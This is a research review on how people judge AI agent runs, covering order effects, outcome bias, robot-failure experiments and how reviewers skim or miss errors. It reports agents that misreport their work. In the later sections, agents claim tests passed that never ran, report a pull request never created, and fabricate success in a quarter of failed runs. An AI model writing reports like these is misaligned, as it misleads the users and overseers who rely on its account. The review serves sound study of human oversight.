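Here Sₖ is the opinion after item k, on a scale from 0 to 1, and Sₖ₋₁ is the opinion just before it. The term s(xₖ) is the person's reading of the new item, R is the reference point the person compares it with, and wₖ is the weight of the adjustment.

The reference point R depends on the task. Someone testing a claim, such as "this agent can be trusted with my data", treats each item as evidence for or against it. Hogarth and Einhorn call this evaluation, where R is 0 and s(xₖ) runs from −1 to 1. Someone answering a general question, such as "how good is this work on the whole?", compares each item with their impression so far. Hogarth and Einhorn call this estimation, where R is Sₖ₋₁ and s(xₖ) runs from 0 to 1. The opinion then behaves like a moving average.

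In evaluation, each further useful step raises the judge's opinion a little, so a longer run of decent work is rated higher. In estimation, the judge averages the steps, so a decent step after several excellent ones lowers the opinion. Two annotators with slightly different instructions could therefore disagree about whether extra steps help.

The weight wₖ depends on the current opinion, Sₖ₋₁. It is α × Sₖ₋₁ for unfavourable evidence and β × (1 − Sₖ₋₁) for favourable evidence, where α and β measure how sensitive the person is to each kind. A mistake therefore lowers a high opinion more than a low one, and a success raises a low opinion more than a high one.

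Suppose a judge testing whether an agent is competent starts with an opinion of 0.5, with α and β both equal to 1. The agent makes one clever repair, worth +0.6, and one careless error, worth −0.6. If the repair comes first, its weight is 0.5 and the opinion rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80. The error then has a weight of 0.8, and the opinion falls to 0.80 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.32. If the error comes first, the opinion drops to 0.20 and then rises to 0.68. The same two steps therefore leave the judge with a much better opinion of the agent when the repair comes last.

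This is a recency effect, and the model predicts it whenever people update after each item and the evidence is mixed. If people give an opinion only at the end, the prediction depends on how hard the items are to understand. With a few simple items, people start from their first impression and adjust it once for everything else, which produces a primacy effect. With complex items, people tend to work through them one at a time even if nobody asks for a running opinion, which again produces a recency effect.

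Long series tend to produce primacy, where early evidence counts more, because people grow tired or settled in their view and respond less to new evidence. In the example above, if the judge's sensitivity to the second step were halved, the judge would end at 0.56 when the repair came first and 0.44 when the error did, so the agent that started well would score higher. With these numbers, the order effect reverses once sensitivity to the second step falls below about 63 percent of its original level.

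An agent run is complex and long, so Hogarth and Einhorn's model makes conflicting predictions about it. They counted a series of 17 or more items as long, and an average run on DSArena is well above that. But a judge who reads only the plan, a few charts and the final report may treat the run as four or five items. The model could then predict either a primacy or a recency effect, depending on how hard those items are to follow. To predict which part of the run will count most, a researcher would need to know what the judge reads and whether the judge forms an opinion along the way.

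Other experiments give some support for order effects when little emotion is at stake. Aldrovandi, Poirier and colleagues (2015), in *Retrospective Evaluations of Sequences*, found that people's pleasantness ratings of word lists depended on where a negative item appeared and how easily they could remember it. Judges who scroll back through a run could reduce this effect. *Long live the King!* (2017) reports that people regard the beginnings of events as more important than their endings, and as having more power to cause what follows. A judge might therefore blame an agent's opening plan for everything that went wrong later. But neither study asked people to rate the quality of work.

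### Judging a decision by its result

The most relevant evidence about judging performance concerns outcomes. In 1988, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey published five studies in which students read about decisions others had made under uncertainty. In one case, a 55-year-old man had to stop working because of a heart condition that caused chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and add about five years to his life expectancy, but 8 percent of patients died from it. The physician decided to operate. Depending on the version, the operation succeeded or the patient died, and the students rated the quality of the physician's thinking.

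The students knew they had all the relevant information available to the physician, so a death revealed nothing new about whether operating had been sensible. They still rated the physician's thinking as better when the patient lived. In other versions, they considered a successful decision maker more competent and were more willing to let that person decide for them. The same happened with gambles for money. Students who were asked said outcomes should not affect such ratings, but outcomes affected their own.

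This is outcome bias, and it also appears when an algorithm makes the decision. In *Ain't blaming you* (Ismagilova and Ploner, 2025), one participant entrusted a risky investment to another, who could make the decision personally or hand it to an algorithm. The first participant then rewarded or penalised the second, either before or after learning how the investment had turned out. Results strongly influenced these evaluations whether the person or the algorithm had made the decision. A single financial decision is quite different from a long run of tool calls, but the participants were evaluating performance and not their own pain.

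Suppose two agents each delete a folder of old files without making a backup. In one run nobody needs the files, and in the other the user discovers that they contained the only copy of a contract. If both agents had the same information, their decisions were equally careless. A judge who rates the second agent's decision as worse shows outcome bias, but preferring the first run as a whole is not necessarily biased, because that run left the user better off. Trajectory-level preferences do not separate these two judgments, since a single label covers both the result and how the agent reached it.

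Outcome bias can also look like an end effect. The result of a run usually appears in its last steps or in the final report, so a judge who cares only about the result will seem to overweight the ending. An experiment could separate the two by showing judges runs with the same result but different late steps, or by telling judges the result before they read the run. If late steps still counted for more than early ones, outcome bias could not fully explain the end effect.

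### Predictions for judging agents

The table below applies these findings to agent runs, though none of the evidence comes from people judging such runs. "Close" means people in the experiments evaluated someone else's decisions. "Carried over" means they rated experiences such as sounds, gifts or days. "Derived" means the prediction follows from the assumptions of the belief-adjustment model.

| Feature of the run | Prediction | How directly the evidence supports it |
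|---|---|---|
| Late steps | Extra weight if judges update as they read and stay attentive; less in very long runs | Derived. Carried over from sounds, where endings mattered in every task, but days showed no such effect |
| Early steps | Extra weight if judges form an opinion quickly and then tire | Derived. Carried over from recalled lottery outcomes |
| Worst step | Lowers the verdict by more than its share of the run | Carried over from days and weeks, with fairly consistent results |
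| Best step | Usually little extra weight | Carried over, with mixed results: the better of two gifts seemed to decide the rating |
| Length | Little weight when judges rate runs singly, more when they compare runs; could help or hurt a run | Carried over from sounds, where longer was always worse |
| Outcome | A good result improves ratings of the decisions that led to it | Close. Shown for medical decisions, gambles and investments, including one test with an algorithm |

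## Do people weight late steps more when they judge robots, dialogues and AI agents?

People sometimes weight late steps more. In the closest controlled test, people who saw a robot fail at the end remembered it as less competent than did people who saw the same failures earlier. Other robot studies give weaker or conflicting results, and two dialogue studies conflict on whether early or late turns count more. No published experiment appears to have tested this for a language-model agent's run.

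### The same six robot videos in three orders

In *Recency Bias in Task Performance History Affects Perceptions of Robot Competence*, Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues (2024) showed 53 people six videos of a robot arm fetching parts for a flat-pack table. The arm delivered all the parts in two videos, some of the parts in two, and none in the other two. Everyone saw the same videos, but the failures came first, in the middle or last, depending on the participant. After each video, participants rated from 1 to 7 how competently the robot had done that task. After the last one, they played a short memory game to separate the videos from the final questions, then rated the robot as a whole.

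| Position of the two failures | Average of the ratings after each video | Final rating on a similar question | Final competence scale (7 items) | Final trust scale (4 items) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 3.46 | 3.44 | 2.93 | 3.68 |
| Third and fourth | 3.73 | 3.56 | 2.88 | 3.65 |
| Fifth and sixth | 3.61 | 2.18 | 2.01 | 2.59 |

All three groups saw the same successes and failures, so judges who added up or averaged the videos would give the same final rating in every group. The ratings after each video were about the same across groups, which suggests that order changed how people combined the tasks rather than how they saw each one. Only the group that saw the failures last gave a final rating well below the average of its earlier ratings, though its failures came just two places later than the middle group's.

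The failures in the middle probably did little harm because a success followed them. Luebbers and colleagues call the result a recency bias, but extra weight on the last video should also have lifted the other two groups above their earlier averages, which did not happen. The peak–end rule, which averages the peak and the end, fits the results better. If a success scores 7, a partial success 4 and a failure 1, all three orders average 4. With the worst video as the peak, the peak–end score is also 4 when the failures come first or in the middle, because the peak is 1 and the end is 7. When the failures come last, the peak and the end are both 1, so the score is 1. The actual drop also occurred only when the failures came last, but it was about half as large as this calculation predicts.

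Participants could also produce a similar result by sensibly predicting how the robot would perform next. Some of the final questions asked whether they could rely on the robot, and a robot that succeeds twice, then half-succeeds, then fails looks as if it is breaking down. But if people were following the trend, the robot that improved steadily should have scored higher than the one that failed in the middle, and the two scored about the same. With only about 18 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference between those two robots, or a small effect of early failures.

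These participants answered from memory, unlike an annotator with the run on screen. They had also rated each video as they went, and the belief-adjustment model predicts that this favours recent evidence. Luebbers and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people watched an ultimate frisbee player show skills in improving or worsening order. People who gave one assessment at the end put more weight on the early skills, but people who assessed each skill separately did not. An annotator who votes once, after reading a whole run, is more like the people who gave one assessment at the end.

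### Robots that fail early, late or repeatedly

*Evaluating people's perceptions of trust in a robot* (Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues, 2020) came to the opposite conclusion about timing. Six participants each had six sessions with a robot in a real house over three weeks. On either the first day or the last, the robot told a visitor something private about the participant and appeared to have left the gas on. It did everything else correctly. The researchers then staged a fire alarm and asked each participant how to handle the fire.

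Rossi and colleagues conclude that a robot's early errors do more harm than late ones, because people form their view of a robot at the start. None of the three people who saw the errors on the first day wanted the robot's help with the fire. One chose to fight it alone and two chose to call the fire brigade. Of the three who saw the errors on the last day, two left the fire to the robot and one fought it with the robot.

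Three people per group are too few to establish this, and the questionnaire results suggested the opposite. The participants who called the fire brigade rated the robot's reliability at 6.17 out of 7, while those who trusted it with the fire rated it at 4.17. So participants trusted the robot with late errors more in the emergency but rated it less reliable. A trajectory-level preference is more like the reliability rating than the emergency choice, because it concerns work already done.

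In an earlier and larger online test, described in *The impact of peoples' personal dispositions and personalities on their trust*, the same team (Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues, 2018) analysed the answers of 154 people who followed a storyboard about a household robot. In one version, the robot made three severe errors at the start, such as charging a phone in the toaster, and three trivial ones at the end. Another version reversed this order. More people trusted the robot to deal with a kitchen fire when the severe errors came last, but the difference could easily be chance.

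In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 326 people videos of a robot arm trying to put a plastic bottle in a bin. Before and after the first video, participants bet $2 on either the robot's next attempt or a coin toss, and said how confident they were. The bet and the confidence rating together gave a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to 5 (very confident in the robot).

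The average score fell by 3.4 points when the arm pushed the bottle around without picking it up and the video ended there. It rose by 0.2 when the robot failed in the same way but then succeeded. Violette and colleagues tested five kinds of failure and found no reliable difference between videos in which the robot recovered and a video in which it succeeded immediately.

This looks like a strong recency effect, but no video showed a success followed by a failure, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of order. The final attempt also decided whether the bottle reached the bin, so people may have cared about the result rather than when the failure happened.

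All participants then watched two more videos, in which the robot succeeded. Those whose first video had ended in failure still had less confidence in the robot, with an average score of 3.88 against 4.58 for the others. The robot's overall success rate could explain this gap without a lasting first impression, since these participants had seen it succeed in two of three videos, while the others had seen it succeed in all three.

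A late failure might also hurt trust because it is unexpected. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 people solve six puzzles with a robot that failed during the second, fourth and sixth. It froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place or failed to pick one up. Participants considered freezing the mildest failure. Tabatabaei and colleagues report that trust fell more sharply when a severe failure followed a mild one. They suggest that a mild failure leads people to expect a fairly reliable robot, so a severe one comes as a shock.

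The evidence for this is mixed. The severity of the previous failure affected trust, but the test of whether this effect depended on the severity of the current failure was inconclusive (p = 0.19). That test also had little data, because most participants saw each kind of failure once and only the six who saw the robot freeze three times could show how people react to consecutive mild failures. The kind of failure and the robot's response to it affected ratings of the robot's intelligence, but the severity of the previous failure had no detectable effect on them. Ratings after the third failure were not reliably lower than after the second.

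If surprise matters, a serious error late in a smooth agent run could lower the judge's rating more than the same error in a run that had already gone badly. The order of steps would then affect the verdict even if the judge gave the last step no special weight.

Ratings taken during an interaction show how quickly opinions can change. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), average trust rose from 65 to 77 after a robot delivered materials successfully, fell to 57 after a failure, and returned to 66 after an apology. But recent errors do not always leave people with a low opinion. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), trust in a bathing-assistance robot dropped when the robot began making errors, then returned almost to its starting level while the errors continued. The reason is unclear, but people may have grown used to the errors or decided they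 were minor.

### Early and late turns in dialogue

Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2022) found in *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* that late turns mattered more. They used 40 conversations in which one person recommended films to another, and asked annotators to treat the recommender as an automated system. For each conversation, five annotators rated three of the recommender's replies, then rated the whole conversation on a new page and could not go back.

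When the user accepted a suggestion in the final turn, it affected the overall rating more than the earlier turns did. The annotators also left 200 comments explaining their ratings, and about 11 percent mentioned success at the end. One wrote, "The system finally recommends a good movie at the very end." Annotators often forgave a slow start, giving satisfactory ratings to 64 percent of the conversations in which the recommender made no suitable suggestion within three exchanges.

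In *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, Chu, Ai and colleagues (2024) found that users gave more weight to early turns when they judged a whole conversation. The study collected 1,131 conversations over 45 days from 51 people, who brought their own questions to a search assistant they knew was simulated. Other people played the assistant, using search engines. The users rated each reply and the whole conversation.

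Chu and colleagues then predicted each overall rating from a weighted average of the ratings for single replies. The predictions worked best when early replies had more weight, but the improvement was small. They tested whether the predictions could identify which of two conversations the same user had rated higher. With the users' own ratings of the replies, a formula with equal weights was right 86.3 percent of the time, compared with 87.4 percent for a formula that took position into account.

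The two studies may disagree because people give most weight to the turn that meets the user's need, which comes at different points in the two kinds of conversation. In a film conversation, this is the turn where the user accepts a suggestion, often at the end. In a search conversation, it may be the first reply, if that answers the main question and the rest is follow-up. Siro and colleagues' other results fit this explanation, since ratings of task success correlated at 0.83 with the overall impression.

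Length could also contribute, since the search conversations averaged only about three replies and "early" often meant the first of three. Users also decided when to stop. If a poor first reply made someone give up, that reply was both first and last, and the data cannot show which position mattered. An agent run with dozens of steps has a much longer middle, and the agent usually decides when it ends.

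The raters also had different information. Chu and colleagues' users knew what they wanted to find out, while Siro and colleagues' annotators had to infer from a transcript whether someone else was satisfied. Users and outsiders can disagree a good deal. When Chu and colleagues asked outsiders to rate some of the search conversations, the outsiders' combined rating matched the user's overall rating in only 33 percent of cases on a five-grade scale, and in 62 percent when the top two grades counted as one.

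Raters' knowledge of the subject may also affect how much weight they give to early steps. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020), an AI system made its mistakes either early or late, and first impressions affected trust only among people who knew the subject. An experienced programmer might therefore form a firm opinion of a coding agent from its first few commands, while a novice might wait to see whether the program works.

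When people gave their ratings probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because both groups gave overall ratings soon after having or reading the conversation. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) notes that recency effects should be stronger when people answer without delay, which would favour late turns in both studies. But neither study reordered the turns while keeping their content the same, so neither can separate the effect of a turn's position from the effect of what happened in it.

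### The missing experiment on AI agents

In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), people judged descriptions of agent failures one at a time. They considered a failure less severe if they had experienced it themselves, so annotators who use agents every day may be more forgiving than new users. The study did not vary where in a run a failure occurred, so it can't show whether people weight late failures more.

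In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students used an agent for several tasks and rated their trust in it after each. They trusted it much less after it sent an email without showing it to them first than after a higher-stakes task in which it identified a file they could check themselves. Their trust apparently depended on whether they could still correct a mistake. Agents often send, submit or publish something near the end of a run, so judges could seem to give late steps more weight when they are reacting to steps that the user cannot undo.

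A researcher could test the effect of position directly with a task made up of separate parts, such as analysing house sales in five districts. In one district, the agent uses the wrong column, notices the mistake and redoes the work. The researcher then makes three versions of the run, with this district first, third or last. Because the analyses don't depend on each other, all three versions have the same steps, result and final report.

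Each judge would compare one version with a run by another agent and choose the better of the two. The other agent's run would be the same for every judge. No judge would see two versions, since the rearrangement would then be obvious. If position has no effect, all three versions should win equally often.

*Task-State Governance* (2026) shows that replaying a fixed run is practical. In its study, 37 people supervised the same recorded agent run through two interfaces. Average trust was 5.54 with an interface that showed and controlled the state of the task, and 4.36 with an ordinary chat interface. An experiment on the order of steps would therefore need the same interface for every version.

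Half the judges should learn that the agent's final result is correct before they start reading, and the rest only at the end. This would help separate several explanations that fit the existing evidence.

| How judges decide | Win rate when the error comes later | Effect of knowing the result first |
|---|---|---|
| They add up the steps with equal weights | Stays the same | None |
| They consider only the result | Stays the same | None |
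| They give late steps more weight | Falls | The later error still hurts |
| They treat a late error as a sign that the result may be wrong | Falls | The later error hurts less, or not at all |

A second set of runs should move an especially good step, such as a clever repair, instead of the error, because an experiment that moved only errors could not show whether timing matters differently for good and bad steps. The robot videos suggest that a bad ending may do more harm than a good ending does good. Luebbers and colleagues also cite a study of imagined hotel stays in which bad events had more influence when they came late, while good events had more influence when they came early.

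The experiment would need about 1,200 votes to compare three versions, fewer than the 2,038 that DSArena used for its leaderboard. About 390 votes on each version would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between win rates of 50 and 60 percent at the usual 5 percent threshold. Testing the effect of knowing the result with the same precision would take more votes.

After voting, judges should also say whether they noticed the error. In one of Violette and colleagues' videos, the robot threw away a reusable flask and left the plastic bottle on the table, yet 42 percent of viewers thought the robot had succeeded. If judges miss an error in the middle of a run but notice the same error at the end, the agent will lose more votes for the late error, even if judges weight every step they notice equally.

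## What do people read in a long agent run, and what do they miss?

People who check an agent's work tend to read the plan and the result, and skim or skip most of the steps in between. They also miss errors even when they are looking for them. These habits alone could make judges seem to give too much weight to how a run ends. Most of the evidence comes from small studies in which people checked one run at a time, so it applies only indirectly to judges who compare two runs.

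### Attention drops once the agent starts work

Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Not Reading All of That*, watched four software engineers use a coding agent to write a script that copied data between Excel files. All four paid close attention while the agent planned. Once it began writing and running code, two of them looked around the room, and another made the remark that became the paper's title. At the end, they checked that the Excel file looked right but did not check the code. In a survey right afterwards, when they could no longer see the code, none of them could say how many functions the script had, and only two understood what the first function did.

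*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that developers who review finished work mostly skim it. They use the agent's plan as a guide to what it did and treat passing tests as a sign that the code is correct. The paper argues that these habits are necessary because agents produce more than anyone can read. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 59 percent of developers rated understanding and reviewing code they had not written as very or extremely demanding.

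People can also like an agent whose work they don't understand. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 students build a website with either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that only offered snippets and advice. The agent helped students finish the site, but they understood the code less, especially if they accepted its edits automatically. They knew this and still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy.

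### Missed errors and "reasonable" steps

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on missed errors. It reports three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology firm who had used agents before. The agent worked in a web browser through Magentic-UI, an interface that shows the agent's plan, a description of every action, summaries and screenshots.

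In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting every tuna appetiser from a recipe site, and working out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. They could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again. The outcome was still wrong in one of nine completed pizza attempts, five of ten recipe attempts and ten of twelve aquarium attempts. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth ticket price, so it used an estimate. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

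Four participants looked mainly at the final result, and four others examined the steps only when the result seemed off. Reading the steps did not always help. One participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in the basket and believed it, although the basket held two.

The second study tested three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A citation display explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. A specification display listed the task's requirements, whether the agent had met them, and any assumptions it had made. With each display, participants saw three finished tasks, two of which had wrong answers, and decided whether each answer was correct. Eight of the participants had also taken part in the first study.

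| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7.1 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 4.9 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 9.0 minutes |

The flowchart, which focused most on the agent's process, did worst at exposing errors. But each display came with different tasks, and the gap between 39 and 65 percent is only six verdicts out of 23. People also spent the longest on the specification display and went back to the full record more often when using it, so extra reading may explain some of its advantage.

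Half of the participants defended a wrong answer at least once by saying that the process seemed reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct." The aquarium task shows why this reasoning fails. A flowchart of that run might show the agent looking up day tickets, looking up annual passes and comparing the totals, as a careful person would. The error is within one of those steps, where the agent guessed a price. A sensible sequence of steps is evidence of a good strategy, but only weak evidence that the agent carried out each step properly.

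Hiding the process may not help, because participants also used it to find real mistakes. One realised that the agent had never checked whether the author of a review had a child, which the task required. Several felt lost when a display separated the facts from the order of events. The participant who spotted the missing check also said that seeing an early error would be enough to make everything after it unreliable. This would give early steps extra weight for a reason unrelated to memory.

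For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the full record with a checklist of requirements and assumptions, each linked to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the original one. Half of the answers in each set were wrong.

Accuracy barely changed. Participants judged 77 percent of answers correctly with the new interface and 73 percent with the old. The published averages imply that they missed 11 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. The small gain came entirely from right answers, since participants mistakenly rejected two with the old interface and none with the new.

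When participants caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old. The difference is about two thirds of a standard deviation (Hedges' g of −0.65), but with so few people it could be chance. When they missed an error, their confidence in the wrong verdict averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface, up from 3.6 with the old. This effect is larger (0.85), but its size is very uncertain because the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 1.88.

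The checklist may have caused the extra confidence. The researchers filled it in by hand from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, participants saw a green tick beside it. Participants also tended to check the easy parts, such as the arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere. A preference label records none of this, so the training data does not distinguish a confident mistake from a well-founded verdict.

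### The agent writes its own ending

Many judges rely on the agent's final report. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined how much of a run such reports cover. It compared the agent's stated plan, its final report and the log of its tool calls in 5,851 sessions where developers worked with coding agents on their own projects. Only the plan and the report are the agent's own words, because the surrounding software records the log automatically.

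Their first measure, omission, is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to.

Omission = 1 − (actions matched to a claim) / (all actions)

Omission averaged 0.906, so a typical report referred to about one action in eleven. Much of this is because reports are short. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. Each claim could match only one action, so a report with four claims about 59 actions cannot score below 0.93. A claim such as "updated all twelve test files" would also count as one action, although it covers twelve.

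The second measure, recoverability, is how much of the log a reader could reconstruct from the report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model read only the report and list the actions it implied, sorted into six types such as reading files, writing files and running commands. They compared the counts with the real log using the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. If the model lists four actions, all of them correct, and the log contains 59, the score is 0.13. The average score was 0.20. No people took this test, and the model was told not to add steps that any competent agent would have taken, some of which an experienced developer would probably guess.

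Omissions in an agent's report were only weakly associated with the developer later changing or removing its code. The omission rate was just 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where this happened than in the rest.

The researchers also asked whether reports resemble what the agent planned more than what it did. Suppose the agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It then reads and edits the file twice but never runs the tests. Its report says it read the file, edited it and ran the tests. All three reported steps appear in the plan in the same order, but only two appear in the log. The "repair" score is the plan's share minus the log's share, 1 − 0.67 = 0.33, and a positive score means the report is closer to the plan than to the log.

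The median score was zero, so reports were not generally closer to the plan than to the log. But the score tended to rise as agents departed further from their plans (a rank correlation of 0.55), and in the sessions with the largest departures, reports were usually closer to the plan.

Part of this pattern follows from the definitions. If the agent carries out its whole plan in order, every planned step is also in the log, so a report cannot match the plan better than it matches the log, and the score must be zero or negative. The score can be positive only when the agent drops or reorders some planned steps, and even then it does not have to be. Reports therefore probably do drift towards the plan, but the correlation overstates how strongly.

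One measure, the share of claims that the log did not support, failed its validation. Simple matching rules settled some claims, and a language model judged the rest. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 of the claims the model had judged, they found support for 36 percent, while the model had found support for 67 percent. Agreement was only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.185, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They therefore draw no conclusion from the estimate that 35 percent of all claims lacked support. The model also helped match claims to actions for the omission score, but they argue that its leniency could only have made omission look smaller. The method for extracting plans from the agents' text, which the repair score depends on, passed its check.

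In one hand-checked case of an unsupported claim, the agent reported that all tests passed, although it had only searched through the test files and never run them. In another, the agent reported a new pull request (a proposal to merge code into a project), but there was no sign in the log that it had created one.

In the experiments on films and cold water, the ending was part of the experience, and nobody with a stake in the rating had written it. In an agent run, the agent being judged often writes the last thing a judge reads. If judges give endings extra weight, some of that weight goes to the agent's description of its work rather than the work itself.

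That description is least reliable when the run has gone badly. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied 1,184 failed runs by coding agents and found that the agent had fabricated success in 26 percent of them. The fabrication usually began at or after the point from which the run never recovered. These agents used models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, 41 percent of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* said that agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken.

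### Careful readers disagree about what went wrong

A judge who distrusts the report could read the whole run and still may not be able to tell where it failed. In the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, which had a median length of 27 steps, the decisive error typically came at step 7 and the first visible sign of trouble around step 16. Someone who starts reading at the first visible sign may mistake a symptom for the cause.

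*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a travel-planning run of 223 steps with a budget of $1,200. At step 73, the accommodation agent mistook a nightly price of $317 for the total for two nights. Later checks approved the budget, and one of them corrected a separate sum but kept the wrong price. Flights and lodging would have cost $1,230. The final itinerary named the accommodation without giving its price, so a judge who read only the ending could not have seen the error.

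To build their benchmark, Zhang and colleagues asked 22 computer science students to find the origin of the failure in such runs, defined as the earliest decisive error that the agents never repaired. The students knew that each run had failed, had its complete record and usually spent 30 to 40 minutes on it. At least two students worked independently on each of 294 runs, which gave 310 pairs of answers. The two students chose the same step in only 40.3 percent of pairs, and steps more than 20 apart in 38.1 percent.

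Near misses explain little of this disagreement, since only 10 percent of pairs chose steps between one and five apart. Most of the large gaps came from pairs who blamed different members of the agent team, and the steps those pairs chose were a median of 42 apart. More than half of the pairs who blamed the same member also chose the same step. Practice may help, because exact agreement was only 24.7 percent in an earlier training round.

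Reported agreement is much higher for other datasets. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had three annotators label each failed run in a set of customer-service and coding tasks.

| Failed runs | Average length | Agreement on the faulty step | Help for annotators and selection of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, mixed tasks | 156 steps | 40.3% of pairs | AI summaries of activity, without suggested answers |
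| Qi and colleagues, customer service | 29 steps | 91.2% of pairs | Suggested answers from three models |
| Qi and colleagues, coding | 120 steps | 66.7% of pairs | The same, and only runs on which two annotators agreed |
| Zhao and colleagues, command-line tasks | 42 steps | Kappa of 0.78 to 0.94, depending on the label | A full draft from one model |

Length probably explains some of the difference. Qi and colleagues used the same procedure for both of their sets, and agreement was far lower on the longer runs. But code may also be harder to read than customer-service conversations.

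The 66.7 percent figure for coding excludes 24 of the original 110 runs, on which no two annotators had chosen the same step. If those runs count as complete disagreement, the figure falls to about 52 percent.

Suggested answers give every annotator the same starting point, which could raise agreement whether or not the suggestions are right. No model's suggestion matched the final label in more than 56 percent of coding runs, so Qi and colleagues' annotators did not simply copy one model. But they may still have chosen among three suggestions instead of searching 120 steps. The 40 percent figure is probably a better guide to what independent readers would do on long runs without suggested answers.

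Some of the disagreement may reflect differences of judgment rather than errors. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), an earlier benchmark, told annotators to "allow for some subjectivity" and settled doubtful cases by discussion and a vote. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three experienced annotators first worked alone, with agreement of 0.64 on a scale similar to kappa, then discussed each case until they agreed. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) keeps the disagreements instead, because annotators can have different but reasonable views of how the agent should have done the task. In the aquarium run, one person might blame the guessed price, while another might blame the plan for not requiring the agent to use the official website.

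Given these figures, a vote against a run is weak evidence about any particular step in it. The figures don't measure how reliable preference votes are, because two judges can blame different steps and still agree on which of two runs is worse.

### Not read, forgotten or discounted

An early or middle step can have little effect on a verdict because the judge never read it, because the judge read it and forgot it, or because the judge remembered it and decided that it mattered little. As a rough model, the average influence of a step is a product:

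Influence = chance of reading it × chance of remembering it × weight given to it

If 40 percent of judges read a step in the middle, three quarters of those remember it, and they give it the same weight as any other step, its influence is 0.4 × 0.75 × 1 = 0.30. A final step that everyone reads and remembers has an influence of 1. An analyst who looked only at the votes might conclude that judges care about three times as much about endings, even though they give equal weight to every step they remember.

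Existing studies rarely separate the causes of what people miss. The engineers in Catalan and colleagues' study could not say how many functions the script had, but they had hardly looked at the code, so they probably had not forgotten. Annotators who still have the run on screen can recover a forgotten step only if they know what to look for. A participant in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study said it was hard to go back after missing the moment when something happened.

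Some participants in the same studies noticed problems but discounted them. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, said that this defeated the point, and trusted the answer anyway. Another saw that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes and decided that five was good enough.

Judges who notice an error can also be right to give it little weight. In a pilot study of 50 failed runs, Qi and colleagues found 331 errors besides the ones that caused the failures, and the agents later repaired 62 percent of them. A judge who missed such errors would only be lucky that they did no harm.

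An experiment could tell the causes apart by recording which steps each judge opens, then asking what the judge remembers and how serious each remembered error was. Varying the severity of an error would also help. Suppose two runs are equally good except for one error in the middle of the first, and judges choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula. If 60 percent of judges never see the error, those judges' votes split evenly, so the flawed run wins at least 30 percent of all votes however bad the error is. If every judge sees the error but gives it only 40 percent of its proper weight, the flawed run wins 31 percent of votes when the error should lower its score by 2, but 8 percent when it should lower its score by 6.

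## Do judges ignore how long a run took, or reward it?

On DSArena, a site where users give two agents their own data and compare the analyses, users chose the run that took longer in 69 percent of comparisons. In the psychology experiments that Alaybek and colleagues pooled, duration barely affected ratings. These results don't necessarily conflict, because "how long" can mean several things for an agent run, and judges treat them differently.

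Suppose an agent spends 20 minutes working on a user's sales data, and the user is at lunch for 15 of them, so the user waits for only five. The run can also be measured by its number of steps, the length of its report, and the number of tokens it used (the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, which companies charge for). If the agent misread a column in the third minute and noticed in the ninth, the error lasted six minutes.

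| Kind of duration | Can a judge see it? | How judges seem to treat it | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | If they wait, or if the interface shows it | Longer runs win more often, for unclear reasons | Votes on agents |
| Waiting time | Only if they sit through it | No clear effect on votes, but long waits make people give up | Mostly chatbots |
| Number of steps | If they open the log | No separate effect found | Votes on agents |
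| Tokens or money | Usually not | No separate effect found | Votes on agents |
| Length of the output | Yes | Longer chatbot answers win; in agents' reports, figures and tables matter more than words | Votes on agents and chatbots |
| How long a fault lasted | If they notice when it began and ended | Very brief faults cost less; beyond that, length hardly matters | A simulated detection system and video |

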